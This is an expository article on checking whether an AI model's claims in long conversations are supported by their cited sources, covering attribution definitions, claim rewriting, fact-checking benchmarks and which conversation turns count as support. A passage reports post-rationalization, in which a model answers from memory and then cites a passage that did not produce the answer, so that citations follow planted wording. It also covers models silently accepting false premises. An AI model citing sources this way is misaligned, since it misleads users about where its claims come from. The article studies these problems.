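# Attributing claims to sources in long conversations

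## What does it mean to attribute a claim, and what does a conversation change?

Attributing a claim means linking it to an identified source that supports it. Historians do this with footnotes, and AI systems that answer questions usually do it by ending a sentence with a numbered marker that points to a web page or a passage from someone's files. Researchers want to know how often the linked sources support the claims, because language models (programs that write text by predicting what comes next) produce fluent sentences whether or not a source supports them. Most methods for checking this were developed for a single question, document and reply. But people often have conversations with these systems, where a reply like "yes, he was 25" may be based on a page the system fetched four turns ago, something the user mentioned, the system's own earlier answer, or nothing.

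### Supported and true

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, work through a short passage about George Harrison. It gives his dates of birth and death, describes him as the lead guitarist of the Beatles, and dates his first solo album, "Wonderwall Music", to November 1968. If a system given this passage writes that Harrison was born in Liverpool, the claim is true but unsupported, because the passage doesn't mention his birthplace. One figure in the same paper misprints the album's release date as July 2006. If that figure were the evidence document, meaning the text against which one checks a response, the claim that the album came out in July 2006 would be supported but false.

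A claim is factual if it is true of the world, whatever the sources contain. The Liverpool claim is factual, but the 2006 claim is not. Faithfulness is a property of a whole response. A response is faithful if the sources it should rely on support every claim in it, so one unsupported detail makes it unfaithful.

Under Rashkin and colleagues' informal test, a standalone sentence is attributable to a source if a hearer would affirm it with "According to the source" added to the front. Their full definition is slightly stricter. The system must supply the source as a set P of parts of some larger collection, and the sentence s must be a standalone proposition, which means a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once the time t is fixed. The pair (s, t) is then attributable to P if a generic hearer, at a chosen level of confidence, would affirm "According to P, s", read as of time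 t. The time matters because "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and is true now. "George Harrison was 25 years old" isn't a standalone proposition because it doesn't say when he was 25.

The test allows some reasoning. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes, although the passage doesn't contain the number 25 and the hearer has to subtract one date from another. In a harder case from the same paper, the source gives the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes), and the claim is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer must also know that those three films make up the trilogy. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) calls a sentence "implicitly supported" if the document entails it without stating it. It calls a sentence "fabricated" if it doesn't contradict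 the document but doesn't follow from it even with outside knowledge. Sentences that follow only with outside knowledge fall between the two.

The test does not assess the quality of the source, which Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave to a separate evaluation. For some years, treating unsupported claims as false was a reasonable approximation. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reported that over 90% of the material that summarizing systems added from outside the article was wrong. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls unsupported but correct content "factual hallucination" and notes that it could even improve a summary. The approximation fails badly with newer models and very short reference texts, as the checking experiments below show.

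### Support and cause

A page can support a claim even if it did not influence the model's output. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, therefore distinguish two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a claim, regardless of which model wrote it. Contributive attribution identifies sources that caused the model to produce the claim. They define contribution counterfactually, as how the output would differ if developers had trained the model without a given document.

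That definition covers training data only. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, extended the idea to the context, the text a model has in front of it as it writes. Take a context C, a query Q and a response R, and let v record which sentences of C stay in and which come out. The quantity of interest is

f(v) = p(R | C with only the sentences in v, Q),

the probability that the model would still produce R. ContextCite deletes sentences at random many times, computes f each time, and fits a linear model to the results (on a log-odds scale). The weight on each sentence is its score. In one example 32 rounds of deletion were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

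The sources that support a claim may differ from those that caused the model to make it. If a model misreads a sentence in its context and writes something false, no source supports the claim, even though the misread sentence contributed to it. A model can also answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that fits, even though the passage didn't contribute to the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization.

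Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for post-rationalization in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When asked who plays the Joker in the film "The Dark Knight", the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article on him. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon. Across four datasets, the citation followed the planted words for 14.8%, 14.0%, 9.1% and 2.9% of cited sentences, so their headline figure of one in seven fits only the two highest rates. The experiment shows that a citation can follow wording rather than the origin of the answer, but a model this small is weak evidence about the rates in larger systems.

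Contributive scores can also miss a passage's effect. Deleting the passage from the context does not remove what the model learned in training, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that this prior knowledge can mask the effect.

Most of what follows concerns corroborative attribution, and "attribution" without a qualifier means the corroborative kind. The term "faithfulness" can also be confusing in the literature. Wallat and colleagues use "citation faithfulness" to mean that a model actually relies on the document it cites, which is a contributive notion.

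### Who does the checking

People can apply the "according to" test, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers also use two kinds of program. An entailment model is trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It takes the evidence as premise and the claim as hypothesis and returns a probability, and the researcher picks a threshold above which the claim counts as supported. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether a response or claim is supported. It can handle longer and messier material, but its verdicts depend on how the prompt describes the task.

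*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) shows how much verdicts depend on whether a judge is asked about faithfulness or factual correctness. A human annotator marked 900 short answers for factual correctness, and seven LLM judges then assessed the same answers. Under a prompt about faithfulness to a brief reference answer, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the annotator had passed. Under a prompt about factual correctness, it flagged only 40 of them, but it also missed 17 real errors, having missed none before. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, going from 28 false alarms to 24. For an entailment model at its standard threshold, false alarms made up at least 98% of errors. Most of the false alarms came from true details that a reference of a few words could not include. When the researchers removed such details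 from the answers, the false-alarm rate under the faithfulness prompt dropped from 52.9% to 23.2%. The verdicts under that prompt were not wrong as judgments of faithfulness, but the benchmark was not meant to test faithfulness to the reference.

Human verdicts need a check as well, and the usual one is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among any number of annotators. It compares the disagreement one observes with the disagreement that chance would produce:

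alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

If two verdicts are equally common, two annotators labelling at random disagree half the time. Annotators who disagree 15% of the time therefore have a chance-corrected agreement of 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative number. Valjakka and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa, a related measure for two annotators, of 0.81.

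### Document-grounded dialogue

The standard research task for attribution in conversation is document-grounded (or knowledge-grounded) dialogue. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021), the system at turn n receives all the previous turns, H = (u₁, …, uₙ₋₁), and a set of evidence passages, Kₙ. It must write a response that is coherent with H and attributable to at least some of Kₙ.

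In one of their examples, a speaker has just mentioned having sons who hunt for Pokémon on their phones. The evidence includes the facts that Ringo Starr and George Carlin each narrated at least 52 episodes of "Thomas the Tank Engine", and that "Pokémon" has run to more than 750 episodes. The system replies that Pokémon appeared on television in 1952, created by Ringo Starr and directed by George Carlin. The reply is passable as conversation because it stays on the subject, and half its words come from the evidence, but the evidence supports none of its claims.

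Dziri and colleagues label such an unsupported reply "not attributable", even if its content is true. They call a supported reply "fully attributable" and use "generic" for replies like "I don't know about that", which contain nothing to check. Agreement among their annotators reached an alpha of 0.7.

The two demands on the response, support from the evidence and fit with the conversation, can conflict. A system that only recites its evidence gets a top score for support but is useless in conversation. Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, measured support with an entailment model and fit by the probability that a separate dialogue model gave the response as the next turn. When they hid parts of the history from the system, support went up and fit went down. Hiding parts of the evidence had the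 opposite effect.

### Where a claim can come from

In document-grounded dialogue somebody has already decided what the evidence is, and hands it over as Kₙ. A conversation with a present-day assistant comes with no such list. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* counts system instructions, tools, external data and message history as parts of the context, and a claim may draw on any of these:

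- documents, such as uploaded files, web pages and passages from a search;
- the user's turns, which hold facts about the user as well as assertions about the world;
- the assistant's own earlier turns. OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, a page of its reference for programmers, describes messages in the assistant role as "presumed to have been generated by the model". The same interface lets a developer supply the opening messages, so the presumption can be wrong;
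- tool results, for instance a booking record or the output of a calculation;
- stored memories, notes that carry over from earlier sessions. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Claude now saves these automatically, where users once had to ask for it;
- the system prompt, the operator's standing text, which may contain a refund policy as easily as a rule about tone;
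- what the model learned in training, which nobody can open and read as a document.

Training belongs on the list even though no one can cite it. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) gave models a factual brief about a neighbourhood and labelled each claim in their answers by whether it came from the brief or from training knowledge, and separately by whether it was correct. Scoring correctness alone would not show whether a correct answer came from the brief or from memory.

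A single claim often has more than one source. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) analyses an airline conversation in which the agent tells a customer that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim rests on a turn in which the customer gave a health reason for cancelling and on a much earlier tool result showing insurance on the booking. Neither would be enough alone. The turn just before the claim, a tool result confirming the cancellation, has no bearing on insurance.

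### What a conversation changes

In a conversation, the meaning of a sentence depends on earlier turns. A reader can't check whether "According to the source, he was 25 years old" is true without knowing who "he" is. Someone first has to work out the sentence's explicature, a restatement with the same truth conditions that a reader can understand without the earlier turns.

In a conversation, there is disagreement about which sources can support a claim. Suppose a user mentions a penicillin allergy, and ten turns later the assistant writes "since you are allergic to penicillin". Under the rules of document-grounded dialogue, that remark is unsupported because no evidence passage contains it, though most people would find this verdict absurd. Current benchmarks differ in which sources they accept. *HalluHard* (2026) requires the model to cite references and, in its non-coding tasks, checks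 whether the reference for each claim is correct and contains the claimed content. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants, has an LLM judge assess faithfulness to information, policies and instructions across the whole conversation, and treats tool responses as an exact record. These choices reflect an unsettled question about common ground, meaning what the parties treat as shared for the purposes of the conversation, whether or not it is true.

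What a claim means and which sources are admissible also change as the conversation goes on. *VISTA* (2025) accounts for this by adding the claims it has verified, and those it classes as out of scope, to a store after each turn, which it consults when checking later turns. The store helps a checker detect when a system contradicts itself. But an unsupported clinical claim can stay consistent from turn to turn, a risk that *PsyInterviewee* (2026), a study of simulated patients, identifies for consistency checks in general. Sources can also disappear. When a conversation nears the model's input limit, some systems replace the earlier turns with a summary, a step called compaction. A claim that rested on a tool result at turn 9 may by turn 60 rest on the model's own paraphrase of that result.

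## What does a reply claim once the earlier turns are counted?

A reader can't compare "He was 25 years old" with a source without knowing who was 25 and when. In a conversation, both come from earlier turns.

### The George Harrison dialogue

Rashkin and colleagues build their definition of attribution around a four-turn conversation. A user asks what George Harrison's first solo album was. The system answers that it was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it was released, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old".

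A reader needs all three earlier turns to restate that reply in full. "He" refers to the same person as "he" in the second question, who is named in the first. The second question also establishes when Harrison was 25, which was when "it" was released. "It" is the album, whose title appears only in the system's first answer. The explicature is therefore "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

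"25 years old" would have the same explicature, even though it isn't a full sentence. But Rashkin and colleagues assign no explicature to "the band was The Beatles", because the reader can't tell from the conversation which band is meant. They also assign none to "it was 25", which is strict, since many people would guess that "it" is a slip for "he".

### The full definition

Write the context of a sentence s as c = (c_l, t), where c_l is everything said before s, with the speakers marked, and t is the time. Now empty out the conversation but keep the time, which gives the context (ε, t). The explicatures of s, written E(c, s), are the sentences that

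- a reader can interpret in (ε, t), and
- have the same truth conditions there as s has in c.

E(c, s) is a set because the same meaning can take several wordings. If the meaning of s in c is unclear, E(c, s) = NULL.

The pair (s, c) is then Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS, if four conditions hold:

1. The system provides a source P along with s.
2. A reader can interpret s in c, so E(c, s) is not NULL.
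3. E(c, s) is a standalone proposition.
4. E(c, s), read as of time t, passes the "according to" test against P.

A reader must work out what the reply s means from the conversation alone before considering the source P. Annotators follow the same order.

### Why annotators see the source second

Annotators first see the conversation and the reply, with the source hidden, and say whether they can interpret all the information in the reply. If they can't, the task ends. Otherwise, they see the source and say whether it fully supports all of that information.

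The instructions use examples to explain restatement. In one, a user asks who plays Doug and Julie in "Days of Our Lives", and the system answers "he is played by Bill Hayes". The annotator should read this as a claim about Doug. In another, a user asks how many championships Michael Jordan won, and the system answers "it is the best team in the NBA". The annotator should mark the meaning as unclear.

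Rashkin and colleagues hide the source because people tend to fill in whatever an unclear reply leaves out. Suppose the source in the Jordan case called the Chicago Bulls the best team in the NBA. An annotator who had already read the source would take "it" in the reply to mean the Bulls and pass the reply, but a user who had seen only the conversation couldn't have worked that out.

The procedure produces two numbers. The second covers only the replies that passed the first stage, so it is easy to misread on its own. In a test on conversational questions, a small version of T5, an older Google language model, gave interpretable replies 43.0% of the time without training on the task, and the source supported 82.6% of those. After training, the figures were 99.0% and 87.9%. The second number rose by only about five points, while the share of all replies that were both interpretable and supported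 rose from about 36% to about 87%.

Sources can be as unclear as replies. In another example, a user asks where the Hero Golf Challenge takes place, and the source gives the location of "the event" as a resort in the Bahamas without naming it. The definition calls for restating the reply but using the source as written. Annotators flag such cases and leave them out.

### Questions, presuppositions and longer replies

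Suppose the system adds, "Have you heard that album?" The explicature is clear ("Have you heard the album 'Wonderwall Music'?"), but it is a question, so it fails condition 3. Calling it unsupported would be odd. Rashkin and colleagues leave such cases to future work and suggest two ways to handle them: check only the declarative sentences, or check what the question presupposes. Skipping questions would miss the claim in "Have you heard the album that won him a Grammy?", which presupposes that one of his albums won a Grammy. Chamoun, Saeidi and Vlachos (2023), in *Automated Fact-Checking in Dialogue*, found that checkers trained on standalone statements tend to miss claims phrased as questions. In their example, such a checker returned "not enough information" although it had the right evidence, while checkers trained on dialogue returned the correct verdict.

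A user's question can also introduce a presupposition. In one conversation that Rashkin and colleagues print, the user asks where John Adams practised law and the system answers "harvard". The user then asks what happened after Adams practised law at Harvard, and the system replies that in 1756 he began reading law under James Putnam. The source supports that sentence. According to the same source, Adams took a Harvard degree in 1758 and joined the bar soon afterwards, so he can't have been practising law before 1756. The reply leaves the false assumption uncorrected, but because it is a complete sentence, its explicature includes nothing from the question, and the definition can't detect the problem. The two experts who reviewed the case rejected the reply, but they did so because the source calls him only "adams".

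In a reply of several sentences, each sentence has its own explicature, and the definition applies to each one separately rather than to the whole reply. Suppose a two-sentence reply gives Harrison's age and then calls the record "the first solo album by a member of the Beatles". The Harrison passage supports the first sentence but not the second, since it describes the album only as his own debut. In their human study, Rashkin and colleagues still had annotators judge whole outputs, so one unsupported detail was enough to fail a reply. For summarization, their reason was that two stretches of text can each have support and still misreport the source together, for instance by putting events in the wrong order.

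### When an earlier turn is false

In the version of Rashkin and colleagues' figure with the misprinted date, the system's first answer gives the album's release date as July 2006. The user asks the same second question, the system replies "25 years old", and the explicature is the same as before. The earlier turn determines which album "it" refers to, but the date does not become part of what the reply claims. The reply is therefore still true and still supported by the Harrison passage, even though Harrison had been dead for more than four years by July 2006.

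A verdict of "supported" on one reply doesn't show that the earlier turns that give it meaning are supported, so those turns need their own checks. The kind of mistake in an earlier turn also matters. If the first answer had named the wrong album, "it" would refer to that album, and the second reply would be a claim about that album.

### Rewriting a reply so that it stands alone

Human annotators can keep an explicature in their heads, but most automatic checkers need it written down. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defined the rewriting task that Rashkin and colleagues' explicatures build on. A valid rewrite in that task meets the same two conditions as an explicature.

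The rewrite deliberately leaves out what the speaker only implies. In the paper's example, Susan asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup, and Jon answers that their best result so far was reaching the 2018 final, which they lost to France. The rewrite restores "Croatia" and "in the FIFA World Cup" but doesn't add the implied "no". The omission matters little here, since a team whose best result is a lost final has never won. But if Jon had said "they reached the final in 2018", the implied "no" would go unchecked.

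Choi and colleagues had people rewrite sentences from Wikipedia so that they could stand alone. In the training data, about 60% needed edits, 31% could stand as they were, and annotators judged the other 9% impossible to rewrite with small changes. Experts then compared 100 rewrites by the best model with 100 by people, and judged 67.5% of the model's and 78.5% of the people's sufficient and correct. The model is old, but the human figure suggests that the task itself is hard. In a pilot, news and fiction were considerably harder than Wikipedia. The model also relied heavily on the page title, which a conversation doesn't have, to work out who a sentence was about.

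A claim can depend on context for more than the meaning of its pronouns. *WildClaims* (2025), which extracts claims from real chatbot conversations, gives a simple pronoun example, "It was released in 2010", where "it" means the first iPad. *VeriFact* (2025) also counts a claim as dependent if it has lost a comparison or a condition. For example, "SAFs reduce emissions by 80%" (SAFs are sustainable aviation fuels) leaves out what the reduction is relative to. *TRILOGUE* (2026), a benchmark of spoken dialogue, adds clipped answers and corrections of earlier statements.

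When the conversation doesn't settle what a sentence means, recent methods instruct the model not to rewrite it. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets the model replace a pronoun or partial name only if the full form appears in the question or context. If several reasonable readings remain, the model must return "Cannot be decontextualized". Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, drop the whole sentence if any ambiguity remains, and put inferred words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". This is the automatic version of NULL, but it can affect scores differently. Under AIS, an unclear reply fails. A checker that counts only extracted claims leaves the unclear sentence out of its score, so a system could look better by being vague.

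### Too little context and too much

A rewrite should restore only enough context to identify who or what the claim is about. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", written about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" makes the sentence readable on its own, but it can then match a page about a different Ann Jansson, and the checker will wrongly report that the claim about the footballer is supported. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" prevents the false match. If the rewrite also said that she was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF, a source would have to confirm those details too, and many pages about her wouldn't.

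They turn this into two criteria. A rewrite must identify the people and events uniquely. Among the rewrites that do so, the best is the one that the most documents fully support.

Gunjal and Durrett give an example of a rewrite that adds too much context. The claim "The album was released in 2018", about the pop group Blackpink, becomes "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018", although the original sentence didn't describe the album as a compilation. To measure the harm from such additions, they had a language model write evidence articles that confirmed a response's other facts but left out the added one. An article like this supports the original claim but not the rewrite, so the checker reports an error even though the release date is right. Across 812 claims, after a check by hand, needless additions changed the verdict for 9.6% under a simple rewriting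 prompt and 1.7% under a more restrictive one.

When a reply in a conversation is rewritten, the added detail may come from a different turn. If the second reply, which gives Harrison's age, is rewritten as "George Harrison was 25 when 'Wonderwall Music' was released in July 2006", it now includes the false date from the first reply. The checker then marks a supported reply as unsupported and counts one mistake twice. If the user had supplied the date, the rewrite would attribute to the system a claim it never made.

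Gunjal and Durrett also tested the opposite risk, on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. They counted a verdict as correct only if it was also based on a page about the right person. The last column comes from checking just 25 claims by hand.

| Rewriting method | Average words per claim | Correct, all claims | Correct, unsupported claims | Unambiguous with nothing extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
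| None | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% | not tested |
| Simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% | 16% |
| More restrictive prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% | 24% |
| Gunjal and Durrett's method | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% | 52% |

Any rewriting beats none. The paper's own method isn't the most accurate overall, but it does best on unsupported claims, where a match with a namesake does the most damage. It still gets more than 60% of those claims wrong. In a further test with an older model, the two simpler methods did worse than no rewriting at the point where a biography slips from one person to a namesake, presumably because the rewriter keeps filling in the earlier person's name. This is worrying for conversations, which often change subject.

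Metropolitansky and Larson think that asking whether a claim has "enough" context is too subjective. They propose writing the fullest version of the claim, searching for evidence separately for the short and full versions, and checking whether the verdicts differ. "John Smith supports government regulations" reads well alone, but it comes from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A checker that has only the short version and finds Smith opposing regulation in healthcare will call it false. A claim that "the court" helped George W. Bush by halting the Florida recount doesn't need to name the court, because only one fits.

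A claim and the sentence it came from can receive the same verdict even when the source supporting the claim is about something else. "Miller has been described as an architect" is supported by a page about a John Miller who designs buildings, but the original sentence was about Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. Metropolitansky and Larson treat this as a problem only where the rationale for the verdict matters. In attribution it always matters, because the link to the source is what attribution is meant to produce.

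### Rewriting only when it is safe

A rewrite can also change a claim's meaning outright. Chamoun and colleagues ran conversational claims through a program that makes text more formal, and it changed "the thinnest" to "thin" in a claim about brown hair. According to the evidence, brown hair is thicker than fair hair but not as thick as red. This refutes the original claim but not the rewrite.

On DialFact, a set of claims from dialogues that a checker must verify against Wikipedia, replacing pronouns raised the share of relevant documents found from 56.85% to 67.0% but lowered the accuracy of the final verdicts from 44.06% to 42.71%. When the program picked the wrong antecedent, the checker searched for evidence in the wrong article. Chamoun and colleagues left the claim unchanged and included the earlier turns in the search, which found 81.9% of the relevant documents. In a conversation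 about Paul McCartney, a search for a claim about "Paul" also returns Pope Paul I. McCartney's article ranks first and the pope's sixth, so the checker can use the ranking to decide whose birth year to use.

Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, presented at the FEVER workshop on fact-checking in March 2026, take a middle course: rewrite the claim, but use the rewrite only if it passes a test. Their program restores apostrophes, punctuation and capitals. It then replaces pronouns whose antecedents appear in the dialogue, so that "The public hated it at first!" becomes "The public hated heartbreak hotel at first!" An entailment model compares the rewrite with the dialogue plus the original claim, in both directions, and the rewrite gets the score

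score = 0.4e + 0.2·sim + 0.4(1 − k),

where e is the lower of the two entailment probabilities, k is the higher of the two contradiction probabilities, and sim measures how similar the rewrite is to the original claim. Below a threshold (0.50 for searching, 0.70 for verdicts) the program goes back to the original wording.

DialFact's three verdicts are "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information". The last two are both forms of "unsupported". Macro-F1 is the average of the checker's F1 scores for the three verdicts. Each F1 score combines the share of cases with that verdict that the checker finds and how often the checker is right when it gives that verdict.

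| Claim given to the checker | Recall with one retrieved passage | Macro-F1 with correct evidence supplied | Macro-F1 with retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.51% | 61.09 | 22.60 |
| Pronouns replaced | 55.53% | 61.85 | 20.73 |
| Pronouns replaced, with the test | 55.58% | 62.93 | 23.22 |
| Rewritten in one step by a language model | not tested | 56.93 | not tested |

Replacing every possible pronoun improved the search but worsened the final result, as Chamoun and colleagues had found. The test turned that loss into a small gain. The case for the method depends on the runs with correct evidence, and the last column deserves little weight. The best accuracy with retrieved evidence was 35.54%, while a checker that always gave the same verdict would get about 33%, since the three verdicts are equally common.

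The printed examples also raise doubts about what the score measures. The one-step rewrite of the "Heartbreak Hotel" claim changed only capitals and quotation marks, which left its meaning intact, but it scored 0.54 and failed the threshold for verdicts. A rewrite beginning "The show premiered on amc" passed with 0.76, although it doesn't say which show and so isn't an explicature by Rashkin and colleagues' definition.

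Instead of rewriting a claim, one can give the checker the conversation along with it, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *Context-Aware Multimodal Claim Verification in Spoken Dialogues* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026) found that dialogue context improved verdicts on claims in synthetic spoken conversations, by amounts that varied with the scenario. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) found that adding the surrounding question and response lowered the scores of all four open models tested. The claims in that study had already been rewritten to resolve pronouns and incomplete names, so the models had less to gain from the extra text.

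Park and Zubiaga saw scores drop when earlier turns were attached, even for claims in their original wording. With correct evidence supplied, these claims scored 63.56 alone and 61.09 with the last two turns attached, while the selectively rewritten claims scored 64.83 and 62.93. Their checker put the earlier turns in the same slot as the claim, so it also tested whether the evidence supported those turns, which may explain part of the drop.

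## Which parts of a conversation may count as support?

After identifying what a reply claims, a checker must determine which sources can support the claim. The hard cases are remarks that the user and the assistant made earlier in the conversation. Philosophers and psychologists have studied how such remarks become common ground between speakers. Their work explains why people let some remarks go unchallenged without evidence, and why an unchallenged remark may still lack support.

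### How a remark becomes common ground

Suppose Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately emails Barney the same message. Both men know her plans, but neither knows that the other does. If she instead emails them both in one message, her visit becomes common ground between them. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024).

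Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, gives a definition. A proposition φ is common ground in a group if

- every member accepts φ for the purposes of the conversation,
- every member believes that every member accepts φ,
- every member believes that every member believes that every member accepts φ, and so on.

To accept something, in this sense, is to treat it as true for some reason, usually but not always because one believes it. Suppose Alice tells Bob at a party that "the man drinking a martini is a philosopher". Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier, but he can tell whom she means and the drink doesn't matter, so he doesn't correct her. They then talk as if the man were drinking a martini, although Bob doesn't believe it.

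Bob's response is an example of accommodation, a term from Lewis's *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). If someone says something that takes P for granted, and P wasn't shared before, then P usually becomes shared at that moment, provided nobody objects. Lewis contrasts this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls, when the rules require four, has broken the rules and doesn't change the count to four.

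Hearers often have a good reason to accept what a speaker takes for granted. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Alice says that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob has never heard of a sister, but he assumes that Alice knows whether she has one, so he believes it. The claim that she has a sister then becomes common ground without any discussion.

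Psychologists use "accept" differently. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) divides each contribution to a conversation into two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence that they understood it well enough for current purposes. "Uh huh," "yeah" and relevant answers all count as evidence. In one recorded exchange, a speaker asks "Did you know mother had been drinking" and the other replies that they don't think she had been drinking at all. The reply accepts the question in Clark and Brennan's sense, because it shows that the second speaker understood it, even though it denies what the question takes for granted.

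### Why acceptance isn't support

A remark becomes common ground when nobody objects to it, but people hold back objections for reasons unrelated to its truth. Bob let the remark pass because he thought the drink didn't matter. Other people stay quiet to be polite, or because they don't know enough to object. Two people can have it as common ground that Napoleon was Greek, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even though he wasn't.

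When an assistant says that collection is free and the user moves on to another question, the user has shown that they understood the statement. They may also have accepted it in Stalnaker's sense and planned around it. Neither understanding nor acceptance is evidence about what collection costs, which only the shop knows. *VISTA* uses a stricter version of common ground, which tracks what the checker has verified rather than what the speakers believe.

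The theory is still useful because the sister example includes a reason to believe Alice, namely that she is in a position to know. That reason applies to only some of what users say.

### Four rules and one warranty

There are four rules that a checker could reasonably follow:

- **Rule A:** only documents count as support.
- **Rule B:** documents count, and so does what users say about their own circumstances.
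- **Rule C:** documents count, and so does everything users say.
- **Rule D:** the whole history counts, including the assistant's earlier turns.

Here "documents" includes records such as tool results.

Suppose a shop's warranty policy covers laptops for 24 months from purchase and batteries for 12 months. In October 2026, a user writes that they bought a laptop in March 2025 and that students get free batteries. Earlier in the conversation, the assistant said that collection is free, without giving a source. The assistant makes five claims in its final reply.

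| Claim in the final reply | Where it comes from | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You bought the laptop in March 2025 | User, about their own purchase | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The laptop is covered until March 2027 | Policy and the user's date | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The battery's cover ended in March 2026 | Policy and the user's date | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Students get free batteries | User, about the shop | no | no | yes | yes |
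| Collection is free | Assistant's earlier turn | no | no | no | yes |
| **Claims with support** | | **0** | **3** | **4** | **5** |

The two claims about cover fail under rule A, even though the policy is a document, because the policy doesn't contain the date of purchase. The same reply therefore scores from 0% to 100% depending on the rule, and counts as faithful only under rule D.

### Documents only

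The user can open a document, two checkers can independently read the same page, and nothing the speakers say can change it. These are good reasons for rule A, and earlier benchmarks were built around it. *VISTA* reports that annotators for those benchmarks were told to check claims only against the retrieved document, so they often marked a turn as unsupported even when the earlier dialogue clearly supported it.

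The objection is that rule A penalizes a reply for being useful. An assistant gets full marks for reciting the policy and leaving the user to do the arithmetic, but none for working out the dates. Rule A also gives a correct calculation the same score of 0 as a perk that nobody has confirmed.

There is little evidence that rule A distorts existing benchmarks. When annotators for *VISTA* marked 227 turns again, they moved only eight from unsupported to supported. Six of those needed the earlier turns only to settle what a phrase referred to, which concerns the explicature rather than which sources count. But the dialogues were largely about encyclopedia topics, where answers seldom depend on personal information. Answers at a warranty desk or a clinic would depend on it more often.

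### What users say about themselves

Rule B relies on the same reasoning as the sister example. People usually know when they bought their laptop and what they are allergic to. In one of *VISTA*'s examples, a museum guide greets a visitor with "Hello Marie". The greeting implies that the visitor's name is Marie, and the only source for that is Marie, who gave her name a moment earlier.

In some settings, ignoring such facts is dangerous. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes CURATe, a benchmark that tests whether models retain safety-critical facts about a user over several turns. The paper also compares two hypothetical clinical assistants built on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other first asks about the patient's history, medications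 and allergies. Under rule A, any part of the second assistant's answer that used the patient's replies would be unsupported.

A statement can be about the user without being something the user is in a position to know, which makes it hard to decide where to draw the line. "My battery is still under warranty" is about the user's own battery, but whether it's true depends on the policy, and in this example it's false. Stalnaker's reason for believing Alice suggests that a better boundary is to rely on users for what they are in a position to know, whatever the topic.

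Even then, people misremember dates, and some have a motive to misstate them. A shop would want to see a receipt before paying for a repair. If the shop's order record showed March 2024, the laptop would be out of warranty too, and the record should outweigh the user's word. Rule B therefore works best as a default that better evidence can override.

### Everything users say

Users often know things about the world that the documents leave out. They also set premises on purpose, and someone who writes "assume inflation stays at 3%" wants an answer that follows from that figure, not a demand for evidence. Rule C is also easier to apply than rule B, because a checker doesn't have to sort personal statements from general ones. Challenging every doubtful remark would make conversation impractical, and correcting Alice about the martini would have been pedantic.

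However, rule C can mark users' own mistakes as supported. In the warranty example, the user believes that students get free batteries, the assistant repeats it, and the check confirms it because the user said it. A user who sees that verdict has less reason to look the claim up.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, illustrate the harm with an old example from philosophy. Peter thinks France has a king and asks Mary how old he is. If Mary answers "65", Peter will conclude that she also believes France has a king. Lachenmaier et al. argue that a language model shouldn't silently accommodate a presupposition it can't verify, and should say that it doesn't know.

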